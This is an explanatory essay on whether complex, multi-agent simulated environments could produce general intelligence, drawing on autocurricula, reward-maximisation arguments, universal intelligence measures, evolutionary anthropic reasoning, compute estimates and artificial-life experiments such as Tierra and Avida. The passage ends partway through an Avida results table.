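# Can increasingly complex environments produce general intelligence? The argument and the evidence from multi-agent simulations

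## The argument that richer worlds could produce general intelligence

A machine with general intelligence could learn and perform well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks very unlike those it trained on. Most companies now trying to build one start by training large neural networks on text, images and video that people have made. Some researchers instead propose training an agent in a simulated world that keeps getting harder. They argue that the agent will have to learn one skill after another, and that if the world is rich enough, those skills will add up to something like general intelligence. Most versions of this argument rely on other learning agents to make the world harder, since each agent faces new problems as its rivals improve.

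The technical setting is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The environment is the world the agent acts in, including its rules, objects, other agents and rewards. Training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network.

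Different authors put the argument differently. Reduced to its premises, it runs as follows:

1. Agents learn what their environment rewards.
2. A fixed environment runs out of things to teach.
3. Other learners keep changing the problem, so new challenges arrive, and at a level the agent can cope with.
4. In a rich enough world, the cheapest way to keep up is general ability.
5. So enough training in such a world yields general intelligence.

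Premise 4 is the most disputed. Premise 1 roughly describes reinforcement learning, and premise 2 is a common complaint among people who train agents in simulators. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) observes that an agent stops learning once it has mastered its particular set of simulated environments. He adds that drawing environments at random from a much larger space doesn't solve the problem, because environments that would teach the agent anything become rarer as the space grows.

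### How a second player makes a game deep

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto from the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a thought experiment about the board game Go to show what other learners are meant to add. In a one-player version, the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board with stones. Once a learner finds this by trial and error, it has nothing left to learn, however long it trains. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the black territory and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

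The extra depth comes entirely from the opponent, since the board stays the same size. If the opponent is also learning, the depth increases in stages, and a way of playing that won last week loses this week. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with others, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. A teacher who started a pupil on a small board and moved on to larger ones would be designing a curriculum by hand. Two learners who keep beating each other produce one without a designer, which the manifesto calls an autocurriculum. Neither learner needs a special urge to explore, because trying to beat a changing opponent leads it to new strategies.

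Self-play is the simplest way to give an agent opponents near its own level. The agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, learned this way, and so did AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

Leibo and colleagues call the challenge posed by rivals exogenous, because it comes from outside. They also describe endogenous challenges, which arise within a group. For example, herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing one more animal, but together they ruin the pasture. No single herder can prevent this, but the group can by making a rule and punishing whoever breaks it. That creates a new problem, because punishing takes effort and each herder would rather someone else did it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such chains of problems and solutions may grow steadily in scope and complexity, and they treat human institutions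 as a product of them. An individual with no competing parts faces only exogenous challenges, so self-play in a two-player game leaves out the endogenous kind.

The manifesto acknowledges that other learners guarantee a problem that keeps changing, but not one that grows more complex. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has settled on rock meets paper, switches to scissors, meets rock, switches to paper, and so on forever. Each switch is a real adaptation to a real challenge, but the adaptations don't accumulate. Larger games can also cycle if a learner forgets how to beat its older versions, which is why successful self-play systems usually keep a large, varied pool of past versions as opponents. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not." They also note that the mechanism isn't unique to humans, since other animals have rivals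 too, and suggest that the missing ingredient is our unusually long cultural memory.

### Why general ability might be the cheapest answer

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest defence of premise 4. Its example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do this, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where it hid them, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Pursuing one simple reward in a complex enough world therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence.

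So far, the argument accounts only for many abilities. The step to general ability depends on the brain's limited capacity. A human of the distant past might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. The knowledge that could turn out to matter is far more than one brain can hold, so an agent in that position can't have a ready answer to every situation and has to be good at learning.

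Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence. When it played Go, its reward was zero until the end of the game, then plus one for a win or minus one for a loss. From that reward alone, it developed new openings and surprising shapes and learned when to play safe, though none of these skills had its own training objective. This is good evidence that a single reward can produce a range of skills, but they are all skills at Go, and the paper's claim about richer worlds is a conjecture.

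Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complained that *Reward is enough* gives no specific evidence and keeps asserting its thesis on the grounds that the solutions we observe are consistent with it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to treating reward as a single number. It argues that natural intelligence balances conflicting objectives, so a better model would use several rewards at once. *Reward is not enough* (2022) grants that reward maximisation has proved powerful in a limited class of applications, but argues that it is insufficient to explain what we observe of intelligence and unhelpful as a framework for studying it.

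The objection to using a single number as the reward weakens this argument only slightly, since one could give an agent several rewards and still think that a rich world pushes it toward general ability. Roitblat's objection is harder to answer. If "rich enough" simply means that general ability earns the most reward, premise 4 is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether anyone can build such a world. Even there, training might not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Silver and colleagues describe what a good reward-maximiser would do, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", but a real agent may learn a narrow trick that works well enough and never get past it.

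### One hard world is not many worlds

How would anyone tell that an agent had become general? The best-known formal answer is a measure by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Informally, they take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

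V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within that limit. K(μ), the environment's description length, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Simple environments therefore count far more than complex ones. This is how Legg and Hutter build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

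Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores superbly in one environment and close to nothing in all the others. If, for illustration, the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to the total. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that learner earns at least some reward in a great many environments. They make the same point with Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

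This is a problem for the argument about richer worlds. Success in one environment does not make an agent general, however complex that environment is, and this measure gives less weight to success in more complex environments. Training in a complex world raises the agent's score appreciably only if what it learns there also works in other environments.

Defenders reply that one world can contain many tasks. Silver and colleagues, quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), describe general intelligence as maximising one reward "in a single, complex environment", and note that an animal pursuing its one reward has to forage, fight and flee. That may be right about the natural world, but only tests outside a given simulator can show whether it's right about that simulator.

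Legg and Hutter also give an example of a complex environment that creates no pressure to learn. The environment has so much structure that its description is very long, but the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is an optimal policy. Extra objects, rules and inhabitants push an agent to learn only when its reward depends on them. "Environment complexity" is therefore most useful as a term for how much an agent must handle to do well, rather than for the length of the environment's description.

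The measure is hard to turn into a practical test because nobody can compute K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Despite these objections, any weighting spread over many different environments will still give a low score to an agent that can cope with only one.

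### Novelty that an observer can learn from

The argument also requires a continuing supply of challenges. Researchers call a process that provides this open-ended, a term they long used loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it. A system produces a sequence of things, such as policies, designs or environments, while an observer watches and tries to predict what will come later. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

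An observer who has seen the first t items of the sequence predicts a later item T with expected error e(t, T). The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T has e(t, T′) greater than e(t, T). So an observer who predicts from only the first t items will always meet a harder item eventually. The sequence is learnable if seeing more items before T always reduces the expected error in predicting T, so that e(t′, T) is smaller than e(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T.

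Two imaginary televisions illustrate why both novelty and learnability are needed. One shows uniform random static. An observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that, new frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static isn't novel. The other television switches every so often to an arbitrary new channel. This provides plenty of novelty, but it isn't learnable because having watched the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

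Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and a vastly knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them. They also judge that AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on computer-generated games, stayed open-ended to a human observer for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

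A world that never stops producing new behaviour could still fail to produce general intelligence, because a system can be open-ended without being general. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, could only play Go, but it counts as open-ended on this definition because human experts could learn from its play and it still kept finding ways to beat them. Large models trained on a fixed body of human data are remarkably general but not open-ended, since an observer who could model the training data would eventually stop being surprised by them.

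### Who defends the programme

Leibo and colleagues emphasize the role of society. They think that building ever more environments by hand is a bottleneck, and that researchers who only try to copy individual abilities such as memory and planning overlook what made intelligence increase.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, thinks other agents are not enough to produce general intelligence. The title refers to AI-generating algorithms, which would produce general AI by learning as much of its design as possible, while most of the field builds the pieces by hand. Clune names three pillars of this approach: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm itself, and generating effective learning environments. He cites Darwinian evolution as proof that such a process can work. He argues that no amount of self-play in virtual soccer, Go or the video game Dota will produce an agent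 that can drive or write poetry, because everything in those worlds except the players stays fixed. He concludes that the environments have to change too, and that an algorithm should design them.

It's less clear what that algorithm should aim for. Clune thinks rewarding it directly for producing intelligence wouldn't work, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence and partly because the signal would be useless at the start. For example, you couldn't breed bacteria towards human intelligence by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. He thinks his approach is more likely than the hand-built one to reach general AI first, but says he is highly uncertain.

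The most recent version of the argument replaces simulated worlds with the real one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) still hold that a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. But they accept that the game-playing agents of the 2010s never got from simulation, with its closed problems and exact rewards, to the open-ended problems of reality. They want agents that learn over months or years from real consequences, with rewards such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since argued for the "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. If they're right, it seems unlikely that anyone could build a rich enough world inside a computer.

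Investors have put large sums into this idea, though their confidence isn't evidence that it is correct. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised 1.1 billion dollars by April 2026, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), which describes AlphaZero's self-play as the model for the project. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) put the company's value at 5 billion dollars that September.

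### Three questions for any experiment

The evidence comes from experiments as different as simulated hide-and-seek and language models that set each other problems. Asking the same questions about each makes them easier to compare.

Many simulations produce a burst of surprising behaviour and then settle down, so a short run can't show whether new behaviour would have kept appearing.

Improvement within the training environment is weak evidence of generality, because reinforcement learning is meant to produce it. Success on held-out tasks, which the experimenters keep out of training, is better evidence that skills transfer outside that environment. The agent may attempt these tasks with no training on them (zero-shot) or after some further training (fine-tuning), and zero-shot success is more impressive.

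An agent can appear to have learned its abilities from its environment when they depend heavily on the reward and possible actions its designers chose, or on the human data it started from. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, generated a hundred million formal proofs by interacting with a proving system. Silver and Sutton report that it had first been exposed to about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years.

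## Human evolution as the one known success

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without help from intelligent designers. Nobody designed the world in which it happened or supplied training data. Evolution also fits the argument about richer worlds well. Our ancestors lived among predators, prey, rivals and allies that were also adapting, and new behaviour kept appearing for hundreds of millions of years. The resulting skills transfer to very different tasks, since humans do mathematics and science although natural selection never favoured anyone for doing either.

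It's unclear how much a single success proves. Complex worlds full of other agents may tend to produce general intelligence, or Earth may have had a very long run of luck.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) describes the disagreement in terms of how neural networks learn. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it does at its task. If each possible setting of those numbers is a point in a landscape whose height is the loss, training is a walk downhill. Ngo asks how much lower general agents lie than narrow ones, meaning how much better they perform, and whether the slopes lead to them. The slopes matter because training that only goes downhill can get stuck in a shallow valley.

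Under the easy paths hypothesis, there are many environments in which general agents do dramatically better than narrow ones and training can produce those general agents. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones that combine many separate tasks. Most training would then stall at specialised skills unless the environment had a special feature that prevented it. Ngo mentions autocurricula, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as candidates.

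Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if a general agent would perform best in most environments. The squirrel example in *Reward is enough* therefore shows at most that general ability would be an advantage.

Ngo takes hard paths seriously mainly because of the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly chose tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, but the systems they built could do only those tasks. Ngo thinks this happened because networks get good at exactly what they receive feedback on. Large networks can even memorise random feedback. The loss measures performance on particular tasks, so training doesn't directly reward an agent for handling tasks it has never seen, and no training set could include everything a general agent should be able to do. Regularisation,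 a family of techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, should help, but Ngo thinks we have little idea how far it can turn a hard-path environment into an easy one.

One commenter on the post objected that environments weren't holding AI back in 2020. Progress on Go hadn't been limited by a lack of good simulators, researchers already had dozens of Atari games that no single agent could master, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, hadn't completed even one pass through its training text. Ngo accepted that the case for a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker, and said he was thinking mostly of the coming decades. If researchers had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their own, but still didn't know what to train on, environments would eventually hold them back. The argument has since resurfaced, and Redwood Research's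 *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the idea that better environments for reinforcement learning will push progress above its existing trend.

### The selection effect

One objection to the hard paths hypothesis is that humans became generally intelligent without anyone arranging their environment for that purpose. Ngo answers that every generally intelligent observer will come from an environment that was good enough, however rare such environments are, because there are no such observers in places where life got stuck with narrow skills. Human existence therefore proves that such an environment is possible, but not that it's common.

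Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, work out which evidence survives this objection. They examine an argument by David Chalmers and Hans Moravec that engineers can probably match human intelligence before long, since blind evolution produced it. They compare two extreme hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and such brains evolve on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", they evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

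By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | Non-hard) / P(evidence | Hard).

Philosophers disagree about what probability to assign to our own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some class, such as all intelligent beings. Both hypotheses then give a probability of 1 that your planet produced intelligence. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds between them don't change.

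Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so the odds shift in its favour by that factor. Someone who accepts this should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. The assumption also implies that you should be certain there are infinitely many observers like you, if you thought this at all possible beforehand.

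On the Self-Sampling Assumption, the useful evidence comes from traits that didn't have to evolve for humans to exist. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose you think it arises on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Humans could have existed without it, so finding it on Earth shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards the hypothesis that it's common.

Intelligence also evolved independently in distant relatives of humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million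 years ago and appear comparable to great apes in intelligence. This is convergent evolution, in which the same trait develops independently in separate lineages, and it is good evidence that the steps from a worm's nervous system to a clever animal aren't extremely hard.

It's weaker evidence about the steps before and after those. Nervous systems evolved only once, and all of these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor, so that step could have required any amount of luck. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made brains easy to extend. Eyes are a precedent. They evolved many times with very different anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins and some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. An octopus or crow brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't scale up, much as nobody could turn a chess program into a general reasoner.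 In slides on the subject, Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or our wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

On Ngo's question, the evolutionary record supports easy paths to intelligence up to the level of flexible learning and tool use, which different lineages reached on the sea floor, in the air and on the savannah. Only one lineage is known to have gone on to science. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could be because the first species to get there prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

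### Clues from timing

The dates of evolutionary events also provide some information. Shulman and Bostrom draw on the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, who define a hard step as one whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet can support life. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whom we hear about only if they succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years to pick, it will have taken less than an hour in every case we hear about. So we can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took.

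The time left over does indicate roughly how many hard steps there were. Lock pickers who get through many hard locks within the hour nearly always finish close to the end of it. The chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of those remain, humans arrived after 80% of the window. Among planets that succeed, the share that succeed this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven hard steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

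This counts strongly against a history that required hundreds of lucky events. In this model, successive hard steps also tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so it's very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. But there is no limit on how hard each step was, and a single one could make intelligence extremely rare. The model also doesn't account for dead ends. If some early kind of nervous system had spread quickly and shut out better designs, most planets would be stuck with it, and the timing on the planets that avoided it would look normal.

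Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should raise our confidence somewhat but is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall drew a less favourable conclusion in 2020, arguing that the timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare. Some of that rarity might not matter to an engineer, who can skip the hard step if it was the origin of life or of complex cells.

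### What the environment had to contain

Someone who wants to build an environment that repeats the success needs to know which parts of the original mattered. Ngo offers a list of traits and circumstances that may have steered humans towards general intelligence, and calls it incomplete:

- large groups, and the need to coordinate when hunting
- the calories in meat, especially cooked meat
- sexual selection, with the possibility of infidelity
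- a long childhood and close ties to parents
- the benefits of teaching and of catching people who break norms
- dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses

If general intelligence needed all of these at once, an environment that produces it will be difficult to build, and a merely complicated simulator probably won't be enough.

Ngo then proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, but its enlarged brain weighs no more than the old one and uses no energy. Its body stays fixed while its brain evolves for about a hundred million years. Almost any species would gain some narrow abilities that suit its way of life, but Ngo expects that most wouldn't become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much, and no social species besides humans has even a rudimentary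 language, which suggests that language isn't worth much to most of them. Most animals also lack the hands for complex tools. Others might quickly learn to exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence wouldn't help.

This is a guess about an experiment that nobody can run, and Ngo admits that the selection effect applies here too. Whatever made humans possible probably also helped chimpanzees. If the crucial ingredient was ancient, such as sexual selection, almost every species we might imagine enlarging would already have it, but a simulator would have it only if somebody built it in.

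### Other agents or the rest of the world?

The argument about richer worlds usually relies on other agents, and the social intelligence hypothesis in biology supports it. According to this hypothesis, which Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 and Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s as the "social brain", large brains evolved mainly to deal with other members of the species. An animal that can manipulate others, see through their manipulation and form alliances will do better than its rivals, which then need to become cleverer too. The result may be an arms race in cognition, which is effectively an autocurriculum.

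Biologists have usually tested the idea by comparing species, and the results conflict. Some comparisons link brain size to group size or to how often primates deceive each other, but DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size and sociality does not. These correlations are hard to interpret anyway, because large groups may favour large brains or large brains may make large groups possible.

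González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get at causes with a mathematical model. They start from the fact that brains use a lot of energy. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain acquires skills, and skills bring in more energy by overcoming challenges of four types:

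| Challenge | Who faces whom | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | one individual against nature | about 60% |
| Cooperative | two partners against nature | about 30% |
| Competitive, between groups | two partners against two others | about 10% |
| Competitive, between individuals | one individual against another | about 0% |

The model takes the mix of challenges as an input and calculates what pattern of growth would evolve. González-Forero and Gardner ran it across the whole range of mixes to find the one that produced adults closest to real humans in brain and body mass. The best-fitting mix produced a brain of about 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average.

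These percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, not shares of the credit for our large brains. Cooperation makes up 30% of the challenges, but in the model it makes brains *smaller*, because an individual who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by growing a smaller brain. Competition between individuals can make brains larger, but then the bodies are too small. Only the ecological challenges increase brains to human size.

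The model also contains arms races, in which brain size can cycle or collapse when competition between groups is moderately frequent and there is a lot of cooperation. Getting energy from large-brained rivals becomes so difficult that individuals do better if they stop investing in the brain and reproduce early. Leibo and colleagues raised the same concern about autocurricula.

The search could vary three independent proportions, as well as how quickly the returns to skill diminish, to match two measurements, so a close fit isn't surprising in itself. The same mix also closely reproduces the timing of human childhood, adolescence and adulthood, which is more impressive, although it does worse on brain size in early childhood. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point. Brain size is also a crude measure of general intelligence, and the only skills in the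 model are skills for obtaining energy. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that cooperation could have shaped how people think even if it didn't enlarge the brain. The analysis therefore doesn't rule out the social intelligence hypothesis, but the human case gives much less support than one might expect to the idea that competition with rivals is the main pressure toward intelligence.

### Culture and the shortcut through language

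Many animals face hard living conditions, so those conditions alone can't explain the size of the human brain. In the model, human-sized brains evolve only if extra skill keeps bringing large benefits as the young learn more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, because a child who can learn from everyone else's accumulated knowledge doesn't run out of useful things to learn. González-Forero told the news agency AFP, in *How human brains became so big* (2018), that hard living conditions combined with culture produced the human brain. The model doesn't simulate culture, so the role given to culture is an interpretation of the result.

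It may also help to explain a puzzle that *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes. Brain growth in human children slows the growth of their bodies, which leaves them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than other young apes. That is a disadvantage unless there is a great deal worth learning. A commenter on Ngo's post went further and wondered whether the general part of human intelligence might come more from the environment than from the brain, since people leave behind text, art and sound that help others when they get stuck.

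If culture was that important, AI developers have an advantage that evolution lacked. Another commenter, whom Ngo addresses as Steve, described language as a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking is useless until somebody can understand, and vice versa. He suspected that problems like this are why evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence. AI systems avoid them by starting with existing human language. Steve thought GPT-3 had shown that training on human text was enough to produce a wide range of human-like concepts, and that it was limited by its architecture rather than its environment.

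Ngo liked the point about language and edited his post to include it. He was less sure about GPT-3. He thought its skill at language, arguably without the ability to reason, was the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's skill at chess, though significantly weaker. He also found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced reasoning. Shah changed his view more. The hard paths hypothesis had been a main reason he expected general AI to take longer than some of his colleagues did, and GPT-3's generality led him to think it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be so hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had believed.

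Shah's update looks sound, given how general language models have become since. But it barely supports the claim that a complex world can produce general intelligence by itself. Human text records what evolution and culture had already achieved, so a network that learns from it gets the results without repeating the process.

Ngo also doubted that designers could supply everything else so easily. Flexible tool use needs a simulation where objects interact realistically, and he thought even the best video games were far from that. Teaching a machine to invent scientific theories might take thousands or millions of example theories, and he expected this to slow progress significantly even if it was feasible. He suggested that people who believe they have found the tasks that will force general intelligence to emerge should ask how they differ from those who once believed this about chess.

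### The cost of repeating evolution

Could someone skip the guesswork and simply rerun evolution on a computer? Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost by counting neurons. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that would make 10^24 neurons, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore have to perform

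10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, reaching the bottom of the range would take about a century, and reaching the top nearly two.

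The best-known later estimate comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treats computing power as the key bottleneck to AI progress and uses it to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that animals performed during evolution, which she puts at about 10^41 operations. In *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, Ahuja and Schmidt later estimated an upper bound of 2 × 10^40. They warn that some inputs vary by many orders of magnitude and that choosing limits for them is sometimes arbitrary.

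Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the largest training run today takes 10^27 operations and that this figure grows four- or fivefold every year. Reaching 10^41 operations would require a 10^14-fold increase, which would take log(10^14)/log(4), or about 23 years, at fourfold growth and about 20 years at fivefold. If the figure only doubled every year, it would take about 47 years. An error of a factor of ten in the starting point would change the first two answers by only about a year and a half, so the growth rate matters far more, and there is no guarantee that developers will keep multiplying their spending for two decades.

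The larger uncertainty is in the 10^41 figure, which may be much too high because natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. It barely favoured intelligence in very dangerous places, where animals often died too young to benefit much from learning. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies, and could test a candidate brain without simulating its entire life. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. That range is too wide for the estimate to support a forecast. A reduction of 25 orders, for example, would bring Cotra's figure down to 10^16 operations, which the supercomputer of 2012 performed in one second.

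The count may also be much too low, because it covers only one planet, which we know about because evolution succeeded there. If success normally takes many planets, the computation required rises in proportion, and under Hard Intelligence no computer could ever perform it. The count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, argues that this omission is reasonable when the environment is stored text or an Atari game, but much harder to justify for a simulation of evolution. For that reason, its author is unhappy with people using the evolution anchor as an upper bound.

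The amount of computation needed to simulate an environment depends on how realistic it has to be. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly and sets a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests would probably evolve intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature. This would reduce the computation needed, but somebody would have to design the tests, and according to Ngo, nobody yet knows which ones would work.

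## Populations with no set task: Tierra, Avida, Polyworld and Neural MMO

Researchers in the field of artificial life have been running small simulations of evolution for more than thirty years. They fill a simulated world with programs or simple agents that have to survive, and usually reproduce, by whatever means they can. If a crowded world is enough to keep producing new abilities, these populations should keep developing them.

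### Parasites that nobody designed

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulation called Tierra. Ray, a biologist, hoped it would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared in a short time. He skipped the origin of life by writing the first organism himself, a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself.

The program runs in a "soup", a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The simulator gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest, though programs that make errors are deleted sooner. Random copying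 errors produce mutants. There is no reward or score, so a program succeeds only by leaving more copies than its neighbours.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, without the copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce on their own, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so they searched for the missing routine, found it in a neighbour and used that copy.

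Other programs then became resistant to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared next. They took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could copy themselves only in groups of similar programs, and cheats then invaded those groups.

This is an autocurriculum, because each new way of reproducing created a problem or an opening for other programs, and Ray planned none of this. But no program ever did anything except reproduce, and every innovation was a way to copy code more efficiently or to exploit another program that was copying code. Within 100 million instructions, the soup typically held about a dozen persistent sizes of program. The mix kept changing after that, but the cheats are the last new kind of relationship on Ray's list,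 and he judged that his results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

Ray also had to invent a language in which programs could evolve, because almost any mutation breaks a program in ordinary machine code. His language has only 32 instructions, and programs find each other's code by matching patterns, much as molecules do, instead of using exact addresses. By his count, Redcode, the language of the 1984 programming game Core War, has about 10^11 instructions if each combination of an instruction and its attached numbers is counted separately. He thought programs in a language with that many instructions were unlikely to be able to evolve.

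### Who builds the ladder?

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives its self-copying programs something to do besides reproduce. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to test whether mutation and selection can build a complex ability step by step.

Each population started as 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves. Programs needed energy to execute instructions, and they got extra energy for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. Their only logical instruction was nand, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, so they had to build the other functions from it. If a function needed at least n nand operations, performing it multiplied a program's energy supply by 2ⁿ. The easiest functions doubled the supply. The hardest, EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree, needs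 at least five nand operations and so multiplied it by 32. A program that performed all nine functions got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much energy as a program of the same length that performed none.

Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned energy:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
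| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

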